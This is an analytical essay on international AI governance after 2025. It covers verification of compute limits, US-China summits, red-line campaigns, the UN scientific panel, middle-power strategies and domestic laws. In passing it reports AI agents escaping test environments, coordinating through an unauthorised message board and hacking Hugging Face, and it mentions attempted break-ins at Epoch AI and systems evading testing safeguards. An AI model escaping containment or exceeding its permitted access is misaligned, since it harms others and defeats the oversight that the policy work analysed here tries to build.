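In the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, Özcan, Graabak, Bogerd and Juijn see two main obstacles to an international agreement. The United States and China increasingly distrust each other, and outsiders cannot see what software runs inside a data centre. Satellites can find the large buildings, but they can't show whether a company is training a harmless language model or a system with military uses. The authors conclude that meaningful cooperation might become feasible "only after incidents serious enough to force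 political leaders" to act.

Researchers who study verification agree that it is a serious obstacle but are more hopeful about overcoming it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but they argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace them.

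*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses practical difficulties with verification. An inspector could re-run a sample of a data centre's work to check the operator's description of it, but a model can give slightly different outputs for the same input, so a mismatch does not prove cheating. An inspector could also compare the total number of operations with the declared work, but this is harder if the site performed some operations twice. The report also considers how to detect hidden flaws in chips and how to protect whistleblowers from their own governments.

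A rough calculation shows why inspectors could start with the largest sites. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *Diplomacy*, takes:

100,000 chips: 10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 9.5 months

5,000 chips: 10^27 ÷ (4 × 10^18 ÷ 2) = 5 × 10^8 seconds, or about 16 years

A secret site with 5,000 chips would therefore pose little threat to such an agreement at first. But the essay estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient every year. After two years of such progress, the site could produce an equally capable model in less than two years, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

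The essay therefore overstates the technical obstacle. Governments could learn much more about each other's data centres by admitting inspectors. Distrust is the harder problem, because each government would have to let a rival near its most valuable technology. Governments can also choose rules that need less inspection, as the two presidents do in *Diplomacy* when they restrict public releases.

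### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to an agreement?

The United States and China took some small steps together in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). The channel resembles the hotline in *Diplomacy*. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*, CBS News, 2026).

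Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, and the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

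There is little evidence that AI security incidents caused these agreements. The September channel was part of a package that also covered tariffs, coal and military communications, and Wu reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. AI agents caused incidents in 2026, such as the attempts to break into Epoch AI's website in October, but none has led to a treaty or an agreed limit on the models either country may train.

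The authors have so far been right about binding limits, but governments have taken some smaller steps without a shock like Nova. An incident channel doesn't require inspectors, because each side can tell whether the other responds. The military pledge is much harder to check, because nobody can tell from a missile strike whether a human approved it.

Their claim is also hard to disprove, because if incidents fail to produce an agreement, one can always say they were not serious enough. Even in *Diplomacy*, the Nova breach alone doesn't bring the United States and China to a deal.

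### Europe's exposure and the three capacities

If cooperation has to wait for an accident, Europe will depend on technology that others control until then. The essay describes the EU as caught between dominant powers, with little control over critical AI infrastructure. It notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions to win concessions from governments. In *Silicon blackmail*, American companies carry out this threat when the EU enforces its laws more strictly.

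Özcan also co-wrote a longer study of the problem, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. The study finds that European models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and attracts 6% of AI venture funding. Europe's main sources of leverage are its large market and ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on advanced chip-making machines, but using either could provoke retaliation.

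The essay argues that governments need more technical experts throughout their institutions, procedures that let them revise rules quickly, and better foresight that combines scenarios with specific numbers. The EU took over three years to pass the AI Act, which will be difficult to amend and does not cover defence, job losses or the concentration of power.

Europe can build all three without permission from the US or China, so they are a sensible response to failed diplomacy. But the essay doesn't specify how many experts governments should hire, which procedures they should change or what this would cost. Quantitative foresight is also difficult. Even in *Plateau*, where progress stalls, the largest public models use well over 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, more than twice the compute of any real training run known to Epoch AI.

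Negele and colleagues recommend that the President of the European Commission order an AGI preparedness report, ideally within six months, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. They leave the choice of policies to the report but list questions it should answer. One is whether Europe could develop hardware that lets the United States and China verify an agreement. Another is what world order Europe should want, and they list a "global pause beyond defined risk thresholds" as one of several possible answers.

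### The twenty options in *AI Preparedness*

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) gave more concrete answers in 2026 in *AI Preparedness*, which sets out twenty policy options meant to work in all five scenarios. Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, including Daan Juijn, wrote it. It builds on Özcan's scenarios, but she is not one of its authors, so it can't be used as evidence of what she recommends.

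Seven CFG staff members scored more than forty ideas for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance in each scenario. Besides closer ties with middle powers, four of the options they kept directly concern international cooperation:

| Option | What Europe would do | Political feasibility | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Develop tools to track where companies train and run models, and to keep records that reveal tampering | Medium | High |
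| Code of Practice | Promote the EU's code for general-purpose AI as a global safety baseline | High | Low |
| CERN for AI | Create an international research institute for trustworthy AI | Medium | High |
| Scientific programmes | Build trust through joint AI projects on problems such as climate and pandemics | High | Moderate |

Janků and colleagues argue that the United States and China would never trust each other's verification tools, so Europe could supply them as a third party. They admit that this needs support from both countries and that Europe could appear to take sides. China may well doubt Europe's neutrality, since Europe depends on American security guarantees and digital infrastructure. The United States and China also negotiated directly in 2026.

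The scoring has limits too. CFG staff judged the options against five scenarios that CFG had written, so a "robust" option is one they expect to work in those five. They also expect much less from some options in certain scenarios. For example, they consider verification essential in *Arms race* and *Diplomacy* but less urgent in *Plateau*.

### From global limits to European preparedness

The emphasis has changed considerably since the summit papers, which proposed that governments agree on bans, thresholds and new regulators. *AI Preparedness* rates six options "very urgent", covering capital markets, expert staff, computing capacity, cyber defence, safer open models and safety science. None of the four options in the table is among them.

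CFG has also softened its position on open models since the ban proposed for Seoul. *Advanced AI* says open models enable innovation and prevent the concentration of power, but warns that societies need strong defences against misuse. *AI Preparedness* proposes research to make open models harder to misuse, partly to reduce pressure for restrictions. It also suggests that the EU consider raising its 10^25 FLOP threshold as frontier models use more compute.

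Özcan's position on regulation has also shifted. She and Behrens had called for new national regulators. In her 2025 essay, she calls the AI Act and the EU's AI Office an important step, but warns that they may be premature and could commit institutions to the wrong approach.

Neither the essay nor *AI Preparedness* mentions the summit papers or explains these changes. The later texts mainly address European policymakers rather than summit delegations, and they follow a Paris summit that adopted no thresholds. Behrens co-wrote both summit papers but none of the later texts, so the changes may also partly reflect who was writing. Özcan and her co-authors haven't abandoned the original goal. In their account of the scenario method, they still write that effective governance "will likely require a global framework".

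## How do her proposals compare with others, and what have governments adopted?

Many others want a global framework for advanced AI, but they disagree with Özcan and her co-authors about what it should prohibit, who should supply the evidence and which countries should set it up. Governments have put parts of the agenda into domestic law but have agreed on very little with each other.

### Thresholds or red lines?

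For the Paris summit, Behrens and Özcan proposed interim thresholds that governments would revise as knowledge improved. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society seek outright prohibitions through their campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. When they launched it in September 2025, they urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including CFG, so Özcan's employer has supported both approaches.

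The campaign endorses no specific red lines, but some of its examples resemble Behrens and Özcan's three warning signs, such as AI systems that help develop weapons of mass destruction, or that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. It also lists uses that a capability threshold would miss, such as mass surveillance or letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. These uses are the strongest candidates for a red line because a government can ban them without measuring what a model can do.

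The two approaches overlap on dangerous capabilities. The campaign cites OpenAI's promise to halt development of models with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a threshold rather than a red line, because development can resume. The Seoul paper, meanwhile, included two prohibitions.

The main disagreement is about what should happen when a model crosses the line. A ban is easier to explain and harder to weaken than a warning sign, but regulators need the same tests to enforce it. A ban can also come too late. One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Epoch AI's work with GLM-5.3 suggests that a freely available model already comes close to doing this, and a treaty cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

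As of 5 December 2026, governments have not agreed on any such set of red lines. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse a few at the New Delhi summit in February and define a fuller list at the UN in July. For the end of the year, they planned for either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint ministerial statement launching them, which was already much weaker than their headline demand.

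The nearest equivalent to Özcan's proposals is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement from 21 September that warns of AI systems getting around testing safeguards. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed it. They want mandatory testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). These measures are closer to Behrens and Özcan's programme than to a list of prohibitions. But Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines and independent verification that month.

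In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral made another voluntary promise, to have shutdown mechanisms, by signing Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The promise resembles another of the campaign's examples, a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately turn off. But CeSIA complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

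At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline would fall almost a year after the campaign's. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

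### Who should assess the science?

The Centre for Future Generations paper for the Paris summit cites the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI as proof that the summits could coordinate countries effectively, and as a model for the terminology group the paper proposes.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It too praises the report but explains what made it possible. The British government alone set the report's procedures, and it gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. Even so, the Irish representative recorded a concern that the tone was "excessively negative". The report therefore shows that scientists can quickly write a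 shared summary when governments have little control over the text, but it is weak evidence that governments can agree on a limit, which Özcan's thresholds require.

Pouget and colleagues doubt that any one process can be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gets governments' support by having 195 of them approve each summary line by line, but a full cycle takes five to seven years. An AI assessment begun in 2024 on that schedule would appear between 2029 and 2031.

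They therefore recommend two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments involved in the drafting. Independent scientists would write a second report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. For its host, the paper considers three candidates:

| Possible host | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Close knowledge of the most advanced models | Few members, all geopolitically friendly |
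| OECD | Long record of yearly technical reports | Mostly wealthy members, and China is not one of them |
| International Science Council | Independent of governments | Uncertain, project-based funding |

The same trade-off would affect Özcan's terminology group. A few scientists could probably agree on a working definition of "deception" within months. If governments used it to decide which models needed a licence, they would want to approve the wording, and the group would start to work like the IPCC. Özcan's proposal doesn't distinguish between working definitions and definitions used for licensing.

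The UN chose a different design from the one Pouget and colleagues recommended. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all countries. Bengio's report continues separately, so there are now two international assessments led by scientists. Governments do not approve either one line by line.

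This has allowed the UN panel to work quickly. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The panel published an account of the incident in September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). An IPCC-style process could not have responded within two months. But no government has committed itself to the panel's conclusions by approving them.

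The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led its work on safe and secure AI, argued afterwards in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for dealing with AI risks already exists, but governments have yet to follow one. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and methods for evaluating its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted AI companies held to the same standard as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. Behrens and Özcan had made a very similar request, with the same comparison, before the Paris summit 21 months earlier.

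### From summits to a permanent institution

Özcan wanted a more formal body to eventually replace the summits, perhaps one that grew out of the network of AI safety institutes. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, start from the jobs that need doing and describe four possible institutions. They accept that some of these jobs may not fit together in one body.

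| Institution in Ho and colleagues | Job | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | The UN panel and Bengio's report |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries meet them and possibly monitor compliance | None |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | None, though the Barbados summit proposed shared pools of chips |
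| AI Safety Project | Bring leading researchers together to work on safety | Some joint work by the safety institutes |

Özcan's formal body corresponds to the second institution, which has no equivalent. In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) explain that such a body is so hard to create because countries treat AI as central to their rivalry, existing international institutions work badly, and governments disagree about which problems come first. The paper recommends strengthening the loose collection of bodies that already deal with AI and coordinating them better.

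Özcan's gradual path is closer to this than to a plan to found a new agency immediately. But better coordination cannot by itself produce a single limit that every country must enforce. Governments would have to give some body the authority to set that limit, and they would face all the obstacles that Roberts and colleagues describe.

The summits have been a poor starting point. Each host can change the focus, and at New Delhi in February 2026 it moved from safety to the spread of AI. Ash Center researchers at Harvard report that the New Delhi Declaration had 91 signatories, well over the number in Paris. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027 (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*). Behrens and colleagues had asked for two meetings a year, all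 focused on catastrophic risk. The shift in focus and the less frequent meetings would both have made it harder to maintain thresholds that need frequent revision.

The safety institutes would bring more expertise, but a body that grew out of their network would start with the same members. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues counted only ten countries and the EU as committed to having an institute, and saw China's absence as a serious gap.

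The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also disagree about global governance. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Each country is also building its own group. The United States leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain initiative with 24 signatories, and China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members. The first obstacle Roberts and colleagues identified has, if anything, grown since they wrote.

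### What could middle powers do?

Özcan's texts address Europe and the countries attending the summits. They offer no strategy for middle powers as a group, meaning countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada that influence AI but do not lead its development. Others have proposed two quite different strategies for them.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper co-written by Bengio, proposes that these countries, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together. It argues that they must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems or limit their use of them and fall behind. The countries would pool computing capacity, data and research, and specialise in reliable AI for industries that cannot tolerate errors. The paper cites CERN and Airbus as precedents.

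The paper estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. Even if every other country joined and contributed every chip, the partnership would have:

100% − 75% − 15% = 10%

This is less than a seventh of the American total. Several companies share that total, so the pool might still rival one of them, but only if its members gave up most other uses of their chips. The authors accept that keeping up would probably require much more investment. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Some of them now work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave.

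Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that matching the leaders across the whole industry is unrealistic. It recommends "modular sovereignty", which means keeping independent capacity in the most important places and accepting dependence elsewhere. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share some large projects, including major training runs, but concentrate on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price.

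Governments would create the market by promising to buy the products. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. Committing 1% of that would come to €20 billion a year, twice the public money offered in the EU's July 2026 tender for AI gigafactories. Trade rules limit how far governments can favour suppliers from partner countries, although Brookings thinks security exceptions allow some preference.

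Both plans risk American retaliation. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter telling countries that they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The draft does not name China, so it could also apply to a project run by American allies.

The two papers differ on whether middle powers can reach the frontier, and the Brookings plan is more cautious and probably safer. Neither paper is mainly about reducing catastrophic risk. A successful joint laboratory would be another frontier developer, and Özcan's thresholds would have to cover it too.

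Middle powers could instead write rules without the superpowers. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which coalitions of smaller countries concluded without the largest military powers. The nuclear treaty is a discouraging example because no nuclear-armed state has joined it and it has not eliminated any warheads. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness unless its members barred models that broke the rules from their markets. The EU's market is large enough to make that threat serious.

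### Which parts are now law?

Behrens and Özcan objected that AI developers set their own limits and decide for themselves whether they have met them. Several governments have since introduced binding duties, though nothing suggests that the CFG papers caused this.

The EU has gone furthest. Companies that offer models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can now enforce these duties. A voluntary Code of Practice helps companies show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter must define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. The Commission can challenge a company's limit, but it has not set a common limit for all of them.

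American states rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which would be $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

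Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits add the outside check that Behrens and Özcan wanted.

California's law also contains part of a true risk threshold. It specifies how severe the harm must be, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But it sets no maximum probability, and companies still choose the capability thresholds in their frameworks. Developers therefore still make much of the value judgement that Behrens and Özcan wanted public authorities to make.

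The federal government has used stronger powers with fewer published rules. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, an export-control directive required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses the view that this amounts to licensing in practice, although the order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

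This is outside oversight, but it works in almost the opposite way to a threshold, which lets developers know in advance which result will stop a release. Here the government stopped a release first, and in November it was still refusing to disclose information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without seeing the limit, companies cannot design models to meet it, and other governments cannot copy or recognise it.

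Compute triggers, published frameworks, incident reports, independent audits and the power to withdraw a model all exist, or soon will, in at least one jurisdiction. Countries still have not agreed on a compute threshold or a shared duty to report incidents, and no international body can inspect a developer. No government has adopted Özcan's proposed "adequacy decisions" for low-risk models approved abroad.
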